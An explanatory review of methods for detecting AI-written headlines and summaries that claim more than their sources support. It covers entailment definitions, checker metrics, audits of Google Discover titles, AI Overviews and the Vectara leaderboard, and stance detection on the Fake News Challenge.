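# Detecting AI-written titles and summaries that claim more than their source supports

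## What does it mean for a title or summary to claim more than its source supports?

AI systems now write many of the headlines, titles, abstracts and summaries of longer texts. These are useful because they save people from reading the full text, but that also means many readers never compare the two. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of news previews on social media, cites an estimate that users share more than 75% of links without clicking on them. *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which even people who read a whole article were likely to keep the impression they got from its headline.

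Chesney and colleagues begin with the headline "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer", from the website of the Express, a British newspaper. In the article, a cancer researcher called outdoor air pollution "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths". The headline writer invented nothing but dropped "a" and "environmental", which misleadingly turned one major environmental cause into the chief cause of any kind. The article also quoted someone who named smoking as a much bigger risk.

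The *source* is the text that a person or an AI system worked from when writing a title or summary. A *claim* is one checkable statement in that title or summary. A claim is *unsupported* if the source contradicts it or contains nothing that settles whether it is true. An *overstatement* is an unsupported claim that goes beyond the source in strength, certainty, causality or scope.

### One report and five titles

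Suppose an AI system has to write a title for the following invented report.

> Researchers found that 112 people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls than people of the same age who drank none. They caution that the study's design cannot show whether coffee was the cause.

Here are five candidates.

| Name | Title | Relation to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | Entailed |
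| Causal | Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60 | Neutral |
| Wrong number | 1,120 people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | Contradicted |
| Population dropped | People who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | Neutral |
| Vague | Researchers studied coffee and older people | Entailed |

### Entailed, contradicted, neutral

The labels in the right-hand column come from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of predicting how one text bears on the truth of another. Definitions of *entailment* usually start from the guidelines for the Text Analysis Conference's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), which say that a text entails a statement if someone reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses *contradiction* when the reader can infer the statement's negation, and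 *neutral* when the text neither entails nor contradicts the statement.

For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues turned these labels into instructions for crowdworkers and collected about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each worker read a photo caption and wrote three more: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (entailed), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradicted).

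Two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues point out that a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both concern the same boat. We can assume this of a title and its text, because readers expect a title to describe the text beneath it. A title that gives the number of coffee drinkers as 1,120 therefore contradicts a text that gives it as 112.

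The causal title is a closer call. The coffee study states that its design could not show whether coffee prevents falls. That leaves the question open, so the title is neutral. The title "Study proves daily coffee cut falls" would be contradicted, because the study says it could not prove this. For detecting overstatement, telling neutral from contradicted matters less than telling either one from entailed.

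The title that drops the population claims more than its source supports because readers will take it to be about coffee drinkers in general. It is literally true of some people, those over 60, but entailment in this sense depends on how people ordinarily read. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives a similar example. A report that most passengers survived a crash entails that some died, although logically everyone might have lived.

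Korman and colleagues also find a fault in the standard definition. A reader told that John entered a raffle with a million tickets may well infer that he most probably lost, but isn't entitled to conclude that he did, because somebody wins. They therefore require that a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the statement itself, not merely its probability. Similarly, someone who knows that caffeine keeps people alert may think it likely that coffee prevented some of the falls, but that does not make the causal title a fair account of the report. Korman and colleagues add that the relation varies with the audience, since a chemist can draw conclusions from a sentence about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate that other readers cannot. A title in a specialist journal can presumably assume more background knowledge than one in a newspaper.

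### Why a true statement can be unsupported

The Text Analysis Conference guidelines allow readers to use background knowledge when judging whether a text supports a statement. The text and that knowledge together must entail the statement, but the knowledge alone must not. Otherwise, every well-known truth would count as supported by every source.

People often confuse a summary's *faithfulness*, which is its agreement with the source, with its *factuality*, which is its agreement with the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of AI-written summaries with expert labels, illustrates the difference with a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but not factual if it repeats a mistake in its source.

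*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case of this. A model's summary of a BBC article about the race for mayor of London got the candidate's surname wrong but correctly gave the year as 2016, which appeared nowhere in the article. Similarly, if a large randomized trial later proved that coffee prevents falls, the causal title in the coffee example would be factual but still unfaithful to the report, which contained no such evidence.

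Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add true information that is not in its source. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve the summary. Bao and colleagues created a "benign" label for additions that readers would accept or welcome, and a "questionable" label for cases on which people differ. Their annotators, mostly specialists, agreed fairly well on clear cases (0.748, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well (0.58) when questionable cases counted as a separate class.

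The argument for strictness is that a reader who has only the summary cannot tell an addition that happens to be true from one that is false. When Maynez and colleagues examined the systems of 2020, they found that more than 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, but the argument doesn't depend on the rate. Readers credit what they find in a title to the source, so the causal title would misrepresent the coffee study even if the causal claim proved true. Strictness is also practical, because a *checker*, meaning any model that takes a source and a claim and returns a verdict or score for support, typically has only the source to go on, so faithfulness is the property it can test.

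### How a title exceeds its source

The simplest way to claim too much is to add something that isn't in the source. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news report about a magnitude-4.8 earthquake in northern Italy, with no immediate reports of injuries or damage. The faulty summary describes a "powerful" earthquake in central Italy that killed at least seven people. The survey classes the added deaths as neutral to the source, while "central" contradicts it. Wrong numbers, as in the title with 1,120 coffee drinkers, also usually contradict the source. A title or summary can also present an opinion or an allegation as fact, as when an article reports that a former employee accuses a company of fraud, under a headline that the company committed fraud. These errors are common enough in machine-written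 headlines that *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024) has separate labels for them.

Reports of research go wrong in subtler ways. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares findings in papers with the versions in news stories and tweets. A writer can turn a correlation into a cause, remove a hedge so that "possibly associated with" becomes "associated with", or widen the population, for instance by stretching a result about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes. In one example, a paper reported that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting among adolescents. The news version changed fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and turned the correlation into a causal effect on eating disorders, softened with "could". The reporter had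 strengthened the relation and weakened the certainty in one sentence, so no single scale from modest to exaggerated would capture the change.

Some of these errors are yes-or-no matters, such as whether the report gives 112 as the number of coffee drinkers, whether it gives a particular death toll, or whether anyone has established the fraud. Causality, certainty, scope and tone are mostly matters of degree. "Linked to", "may reduce", "reduces" and "prevents" are progressively stronger claims, and although the series crosses a real boundary between correlation and causation, a writer can choose wording of almost any strength. Chesney and colleagues collected coverage of Volvo's 2017 announcement that shows this range. Volvo had said that every car it launched from 2019 would have an electric motor, which still allowed hybrids. One Swedish headline claimed that Volvo would make only electric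 cars. Reuters wrote that Volvo was going "all electric with new models from 2019", which a generous reader could defend, and Volvo's own press release was titled "Volvo Cars to go all electric". A checker that returns only yes or no needs a cutoff somewhere in this range, so some researchers have built scales of claim strength instead.

Omission is harder still to detect, because there may be no false or unsupported statement for fact verification to find. Li and colleagues call a preview (a headline with its image) misleading when it gives a substantially different impression of what happened, or what it implies, than the full article would. In their example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, but the article is about public worry that aggressive operations were hitting ordinary immigrants. They built a benchmark of 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. On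 its test portion, one open model with 8 billion parameters recognized only 42% of the misleading previews.

By this standard, even the faithful coffee title can be faulted, because it leaves out the authors' caution about cause and many readers will infer causation on their own. Reasonable editors could disagree about whether that makes it misleading. A checker that tests one claim at a time would flag neither this title nor the vague one, which is faithful but nearly useless. Support is only one virtue of a title, and a writer can achieve it by giving the reader almost no information.

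### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker errs when it rejects a supported claim or accepts an unsupported one. The *keep rate* is the share of supported claims that it accepts. The *catch rate* is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two. If a checker flags only the causal title and the one with the wrong number, it accepts both supported titles, for a keep rate of 100%, and flags two of the three unsupported ones, for a catch rate of 67%. Its balanced accuracy is 83%.

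Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 80% here, but it becomes a poor summary when unsupported claims are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI judges on 1,000 cases, 83 of which were violations the judges had to detect. The table treats those 83 as unsupported claims and the other 917 as supported, and adds a checker that accepts everything.

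| | Flagged, of 83 unsupported | Accepted, of 917 supported | Catch rate | Keep rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 784 | 75.9% | 85.5% | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge B | 47 | 848 | 56.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 74.6% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 917 | 0% | 100% | 91.7% | 50.0% |

Accuracy ranks the three checkers in exactly the wrong order. The one that accepts every claim ranks first, because supported claims are so common that accepting everything is nearly always right. Balanced accuracy gives it 50%, the same as a coin toss. *SummaC* (2021), which presents an entailment-based checker, uses balanced accuracy for a related reason. The share of supported summaries ranged from 6% to 91% across the datasets in its benchmark, so plain accuracy would have meant something different on each.

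Balanced accuracy can also favor the judge that is less useful to an editor. Judge A wrongly flags 133 supported claims and catches 63 unsupported ones, while Judge B wrongly flags 69 and catches 47. An editor who has to check every flag might sensibly prefer B. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for comparing how often different AI models misbehave, and A is better for that. Because balanced accuracy is an average of two rates, it also hides which mistake a checker tends to make. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) measured two current *decision models*, AI models that answer closed questions with probabilities and write no text. Each kept about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 78%. A checker with those two rates swapped would have the same score but would wrongly flag about 33% of supported claims instead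 of 11%.

### Three families of methods

Stance detection classifies a text as agreeing with a statement, disagreeing with it, discussing it without taking a side, or being unrelated to it. Detectors of headline–body incongruence, such as the neural networks in *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text* (2018), learn from many labeled articles to score how badly a headline fits the text below it. Entailment-based checkers estimate whether a reader of the source would be right to conclude that a claim is true.

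## How often do AI-written titles and summaries overstate their sources?

Published error rates run from about 1% to about 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error. Most counted all unsupported claims together, so their rates don't show how many were overstatements. The best-known evidence on headlines is a handful of bad examples.

### Headlines in Google Discover

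*Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (Hollister, 2025), an article on the technology site The Verge, reported that Google had begun replacing publishers' headlines with AI-written ones in Discover, a news feed on Samsung Galaxy and Google Pixel phones. One of the AI-written titles was "BG3 players exploit children", where BG3 is the video game Baldur's Gate 3.

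Another AI title, "Qi2 slows older Pixels", appeared on a 9to5Google article about a faster version of the Qi2 wireless charging standard. The article explained that the faster version typically makes little difference, and its real headline advised readers not to buy it for extra speed. 9to5Google called the AI title "simply false". It also objected that Google put the AI notice under a "See more" button, which made the title look like the publisher's own.

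The Verge's *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* reports that by January 2026, Google was calling the AI headlines a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". It also describes the title "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Google had linked to a PCMag story that reported the opposite, as Columbia Journalism Review noted. The AI titles look like headlines and often link to a single story, so readers will naturally take them as describing that story. Google defended them as titles for "trending topics", which would mean checking each title against all the coverage of its topic.

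These cases show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs. The journalists picked out titles that struck them as wrong and did not count the ones that were fine. Measuring the rate would require checking a random sample of Discover titles against their articles. User satisfaction can't replace this check, because a reader who never opens the article can be satisfied with a false title.

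### Summaries of research

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured one kind of overstatement, in which a summary's conclusions are broader than those of the original study. It tested 4,900 summaries from ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. 4,300 summaries were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The six newer models summarized only medical texts.

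Two coders classified the conclusions of each text as generalized or restricted. A text counted as generalized if any statement of its results did at least one of the following:

- made an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, where the past tense would have confined the result to the people studied
- recommended an action, for instance that doctors should offer a therapy, where a restricted text would only describe what happened

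A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

In one example, a trial tested two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes and found that it controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, omitting the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

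The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. These figures are the excess over the originals, so DeepSeek's figure is 26 rather than 46. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40 generalized summaries, came close to a significant difference. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

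Overall, telling the model not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more when they try not to, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one such wording, so their result doesn't show that every request for accuracy has this effect. Asking the model to work step by step had no significant effect. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

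For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which covers new medical research for physicians. These human summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries (from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the human ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

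The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds ratios exaggerate differences in probability when the outcome is common. If 20% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI summaries at about 55%, less than three times the human rate. The human authors were also specialists writing for specialists. University press offices, which have more reason to promote their own research, might well have overgeneralized more often.

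The main difficulty is what the coding counts as a broader conclusion. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat. The summary's "does not significantly increase" was counted as broader, but many readers would consider that change ordinary summarizing. In the invented report on coffee and falls, the title "People over 60 who drink coffee daily have fewer falls" would be flagged because it is in the present tense. "Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60" would not be, because it is in the past tense and recommends nothing, even though its causal claim is the more serious fault. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. Their rates measure how often the wording became broader, and only some of those changes would mislead anyone.

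All ten models date from early 2025 or before. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators rated summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. This suggests that human writers kept some advantage in faithfulness, although the study did not test whether later models still broaden conclusions.

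Liu and colleagues also showed that the choice of evidence can reverse a comparison between human and AI summaries. On summaries of science for the general public, human writers scored below the average of the five models when only the source counted as evidence. Their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because people more often add background on purpose, while models more often make things up.

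### Vectara's leaderboard

The AI company Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain material the source doesn't support. Each model summarizes the same set of articles, which the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. A checker called HHEM compares each summary with its article, and the share it flags as inconsistent is the model's "hallucination rate". According to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, the current set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words.

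Hobbs and Hinson give the leaderboard's figures for October 22, 2026. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better than all four, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates include the checker's mistakes, so higher rates for newer models don't necessarily mean that those models are less faithful. Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries contain an unsupported claim. A checker with a keep rate of 89% and a catch rate of 67%, like the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson measured, would correctly flag about 3% of all the summaries and wrongly flag about 10%, so the published rate would be about 14%. A model that made no mistakes would still get 11%. HHEM must wrongly flag fewer summaries than this, since GPT-4.1 scored 5.6%,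 but we can't tell from the rate alone how many of the flagged summaries contained an unsupported claim.

Longer summaries can also be more likely to contain an error. If each sentence had a 2% chance of containing an error, about 10% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one, compared with 18% of ten-sentence summaries. A model that writes longer summaries could therefore rank lower without making more errors per sentence.

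Changing the articles or the checker changes the results considerably. On Vectara's (2025) older leaderboard, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of only 1.1%. Vectara has since moved to harder articles and a newer version of HHEM. It also has a second leaderboard, on which a general-purpose language model judges the outputs using human-annotated examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates on that leaderboard of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.94% for GPT-4.1, which reverses their order on Vectara's other measure. The second leaderboard also includes tasks other than summarization, so the judge may not be the only reason for the reversal.

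### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results, with links to the pages they draw on. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the full text of the pages its overview cited.

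The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page contained the information. For example, one overview said that Coachella festival tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its cited pages mentioned. Cited pages contradicted another 2.7%. One such claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contained conflicting information.

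Human annotators agreed with Grok on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, including all 60 that marked a claim as unsupported. Grok missed about one fact in six when splitting the overviews into separate facts.

The rate could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook or similar sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

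On the other hand, the researchers counted a claim as supported even if the pages backed it only in more general terms. One overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars ceremony, but its sources gave only the end time for 2025 and the usual length of the show, so a reader could guess the 2026 time but not state it as fact. If all 4,271 claims of this kind counted as unsupported, the rate would rise to 15.4%. Overstatements are also most likely to be found among these claims.

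The rate is very different when whole overviews are counted. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for all their claims, with an average of about 13 claims per overview. Oumi, a company that makes a checker called HallOumi, also counted whole overviews, using 1,609 short factual questions with known answers. It found that 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. TechSpot reported that Google called the test flawed because the questions do not resemble real searches.

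*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate of unsupported claims. The researchers collected overviews for about 3,600 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

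| Study | Rate | Judge | Compared with | Counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | 31–89% of newer models' summaries of medical abstracts, on a plain request | Human coders | Original abstract, 20% of which had the same feature | Generalized conclusion |
| Vectara, October 2026 | 6.5–19.2% of summaries by the four newest models | HHEM | Article | Inconsistency with the article |
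| Xu and colleagues | 11.0% of claims | Grok 4.1 Fast | All pages cited in the overview | Missing, contradicted or conflicting support |
| Oumi | 61% of overviews | AI tools | Known answer and cited pages | Wrong answer or any unsupported claim |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 43.3% of cited statements | HallOumi, with a correction for its errors | Pages cited for the statement | No support in those pages |

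The results of the two audits that counted individual claims differ most on health. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues put the figure at 56.7%. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, which was too strict. When they checked 100 statements by hand, they disagreed with its verdicts on 19, and in 16 of those they found support that it had missed. The 56.7% is already corrected for this, so strictness shouldn't explain the whole gap, although a correction based on 100 statements is rough.

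The questions were also very different. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions from a medical benchmark, half of them longer than 30 words and some spanning several turns of conversation. Agnoli and colleagues also appear to have applied a stricter test, since each statement needed support from the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both checkers on the same overviews, with the same rule about which pages count.

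## Can stance detection tell whether an article supports its headline?

Stance detection can identify when an article contradicts its headline or is unrelated to it. It is poorly suited to detecting exaggeration, because an article can agree with its headline without establishing the headline's claim.

Most of the evidence comes from the first stage of the Fake News Challenge (FNC-1), a 2017 competition organized by academics and journalists. Fifty teams built systems to classify an article's stance toward a headline. The aim was to help fact-checkers, not to check whether articles supported their own headlines. *Combining Similarity Features and Deep Representation Learning for Stance Detection* (Borges, Martins and Calado, 2018) describes a fact-checker entering a claim, getting back articles that agree with, disagree with or discuss it, and then judging whether the claim is true.

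### Four labels

Each item in the Fake News Challenge pairs a headline with an article's text and a label for the article's position on the headline. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, illustrate the labels with the headline "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams".

| Label | What the article does | Example | Test pairs |
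|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Takes the headline's side | Hundreds left their homes after Israel opened dams near the border | 1,903 (7.5%) |
| Disagree | Rejects the headline | Israel calls the claim false and says its south has no dams | 697 (2.7%) |
| Discuss | Covers the topic without taking a position | Palestinian officials blame the dams, and Israel denies it | 4,464 (17.6%) |
| Unrelated | Covers another topic | Apple has a problem called "Hairgate" | 18,349 (72.2%) |

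The disagreeing article also reports that at least 80 families had to leave because of the flooding. It therefore supports part of the headline and rejects the rest, but the whole headline gets a single label.

The articles came from Emergent, a project at Columbia University that tracked rumors. Its journalists had collected 300 claims with 5 to 20 articles on each, and summed up every article in a headline that reflected its stance. The organizers paired each article with all the headlines on the same topic and labeled the pairs. They made the unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines and articles from different topics. This gave them 49,972 pairs on 200 topics for training and 25,413 pairs on 100 other topics for testing.

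According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, a headline and text may come from the same article or from two different ones. The dataset has only 2,587 articles, so at most about 3% of its pairs can join an article to its own headline. The unrelated pairs are also much easier to classify than anything an auditor would meet, since even a bad AI-written title is usually about the right topic.

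### A system that counts words

The third-placed team, from University College London (UCL), described its system in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues, 2017). It works as follows:

1. List the 5,000 most frequent words in the training data, leaving out common words such as "the" but keeping negations such as "not".
2. Count how often each of these words occurs in the headline, which gives 5,000 numbers, and do the same for the article.
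3. Calculate one more number for how similar the two texts' vocabularies are, giving more weight to words that occur in few texts.
4. Feed all 10,001 numbers into a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It gives each of the four labels a probability, and the system picks the highest.

The system doesn't use word order, so "Coffee drinkers outlived tea drinkers" and "Tea drinkers outlived coffee drinkers" would get the same numbers. It would also probably ignore a figure like 1,120, which is unlikely to be among the 5,000 words.

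The UCL system scored 81.72%, and the two teams ahead of it scored only slightly higher with far more complicated systems. The winner, from the security company Talos Intelligence, scored 82.02%. It averaged the outputs of neural networks, which represented words by their typical contexts, and decision trees, which used word counts, sentiment and similar features. The second team, Athene from the Technical University of Darmstadt, scored 81.97% by combining the votes of five neural networks. The organizers' own baseline scored 75.20%.

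### How to win by answering "discuss"

These scores look respectable until one works through the scoring rule. A system earned 0.25 points for correctly deciding whether a pair was related. If the pair was related, it earned another 0.75 for choosing correctly among "agree", "disagree" and "discuss". With 18,349 unrelated and 7,064 related test pairs, the maximum was

18,349 × 0.25 + 7,064 × 1 = 11,651.25 points.

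Now suppose that a system separates related from unrelated pairs perfectly, but calls every related pair "discuss". It earns 0.25 points on all 25,413 pairs and another 0.75 on the 4,464 pairs where "discuss" is right:

25,413 × 0.25 + 4,464 × 0.75 = 9,701.25 points.

This system's score is 83.3% of the maximum, which would have won the competition, even though the system could never classify an article as agreeing or disagreeing with a headline.

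No team separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, but answering "discuss" for every pair a system judged related would still have worked quite well. Riedel and colleagues published a table of their system's answers, from which one can calculate that changing every "agree" and "disagree" to "discuss" would have lowered its score only from 81.72% to 79.69%, still enough to tie for fifth place. The system's ability to tell the three related labels apart therefore added only about two percentage points.

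Hanselowski and colleagues proposed a different measure, macro F1. For each label, the F1 score combines *precision* (the share of pairs given the label that truly have it) with *recall* (the share of pairs that truly have the label that were given it). Macro F1 is the plain average over the four labels, so the rare "disagree" counts as much as "unrelated". They reran the top three systems and had five people label 200 pairs. The table gives their results in percent, with the "discuss" strategy added.

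| | Challenge score | Macro F1 | Agree | Disagree | Discuss | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos (1st) | 82.0 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 3.5 | 76.0 | 99.4 |
| Athene (2nd) | 82.0 | 60.4 | 48.7 | 15.1 | 78.0 | 99.6 |
| UCL (3rd) | 81.7 | 58.3 | 47.9 | 11.4 | 74.7 | 98.9 |
| Perfect separation, then "discuss" | 83.3 | 44.4 | 0 | 0 | 77.4 | 100 |
| People | 85.9 | 75.4 | 58.8 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 99.7 |

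The new measure ranks Athene first, and Athene was the team of Hanselowski and several of his coauthors, but the arithmetic above shows that their criticism of the original score is right. The system that won the challenge almost never recognized disagreement. Its decision trees alone got a higher challenge score (83.0%) than the full system, with an F1 of 0.3% on "disagree".

People also found the task difficult. Agreement among the five raters (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.686 over all four labels, but only 0.218 when the unrelated pairs were left out. Human performance is therefore only a rough upper bound. If the 200 pairs had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, only about four were "disagree", so the 66.7% for that label is particularly uncertain.

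Hanselowski and colleagues examined the systems' mistakes and found that the systems relied heavily on shared vocabulary. One system labelled an article about a teenager who woke up during brain surgery as agreeing with a headline about a doctor's selfie during surgery on Joan Rivers. Both texts mentioned doctors and surgery. Another headline had "boobs" where the article had "breast", and the system labelled them unrelated. Words like "said" and "allegedly" made systems more likely to choose the label "discuss". Disagreement was hardest to detect because it often came without an obvious word such as "hoax". One article said that if the Joan Rivers story "sounded outlandish, that's because it was", and a system labelled the article as agreeing with the headline.

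Some later work focused on detecting "disagree". In *Exploiting stance hierarchies for cost-sensitive stance detection of Web documents*, Roy, Fafalios and colleagues (2020) split the task into three two-way decisions: whether the article is related to the headline, whether it takes a position, and whether it agrees or disagrees. This raised the F1 on "disagree" to 23%, from a previous best of 18%. The last step was still the weakest. Even when given only articles that took a position, it labeled 387 of the 697 disagreeing ones "agree".

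The test set has only 100 topics, so a system's score on a rare label can depend heavily on how one rumor is worded. The first step of Roy and colleagues' system wrongly discarded 129 disagreeing pairs as unrelated, and 56 of those were about a single rumor, that a woman in Florida had surgery to add a third breast.

### What transformers added

The larger improvement came from transformers, neural networks that process the headline and article together and have already learned from huge amounts of general text. Earlier neural networks had performed poorly on whole articles. Borges and colleagues trained theirs on entailment data first, but found that it still needed hand-made measures of word overlap to do well.

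In *Stance Detection Benchmark*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) trained the transformer BERT on FNC-1 and got a challenge score of 88.6% and a macro F1 of 74.7% on the official test set. In *Section-wise Stance Detection*, Mhrez and Tajti (2026) got a macro F1 of 78.6% with a similar model, RoBERTa. That is higher than the 75.4% for the five human raters, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa is the better judge, because the raters saw 200 pairs, while the model learned from tens of thousands of examples how the dataset's makers used their labels.

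*Transfer Learning from Transformers to Fake News Challenge Stance Detection (FNC-1) Task* (Slovikovskaya, 2019) gives results for each label. RoBERTa's F1 on "disagree" was 58%, against 27% for an improved version of the Athene system on the same data. The test set combined FNC-1 with a second dataset, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

These models still process only part of a long article. Schiller and colleagues cut each input to 100 words or word pieces to save memory, which lowered macro F1 by less than two points compared with a limit of 300 in an early test on FNC-1. Mhrez and Tajti found that the clues to an article's stance are concentrated at its beginning, though some come at the end. This fits news writing, where the main point comes first. But an audit of overstatement that uses shortened articles may miss the sentence that limits a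 claim, because that sentence may come last, like the caution about cause in the invented report on coffee and falls.

### New topics, new kinds of text and rewording

Even on the official test set, Hanselowski and colleagues saw macro F1 fall by about 20 points from their development data, and they thought the test set's 100 unfamiliar topics were the most likely reason.

They then built a second dataset from readers' posts in a debate section of the *New York Times*. Each post served as the article, and one of two opposing claims, such as "Same-sex colleges are still relevant", served as the headline. When the systems were trained on FNC-1 and tested on the debates, the best macro F1 was 40%, and the Talos system recognized no disagreement. All the systems still distinguished related from unrelated pairs fairly well, with F1 scores of about 90% or more on "unrelated".

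Transformers have the same problem. Slovikovskaya trained RoBERTa on FNC-1 and tested it on the debates. Its F1 was 46% on "agree", 25% on "disagree" and 18% on "discuss". When the model was trained on the debates and tested on FNC-1 news, its F1 on "agree" was below 1%.

A debate post argues for an opinion, so it differs from a news article much more than an AI-written headline differs from a human one. Stance detection would therefore probably lose less performance on AI headlines for news than it did on debate posts. The loss might not be smaller for titles of research papers. FNC-1 is a collection of rumors, where disagreeing usually means reporting that a story is false, and papers rarely report that their own titles are false.

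To test the effect of rewording, Schiller and colleagues machine-translated the test pairs into German and back. BERT's macro F1 on FNC-1 fell from 74.7% to 70.2%. In separate tests, adding two spelling mistakes to each text lowered it to 69.9%, and adding the meaningless phrase "false is not true" lowered it to 72.3%.

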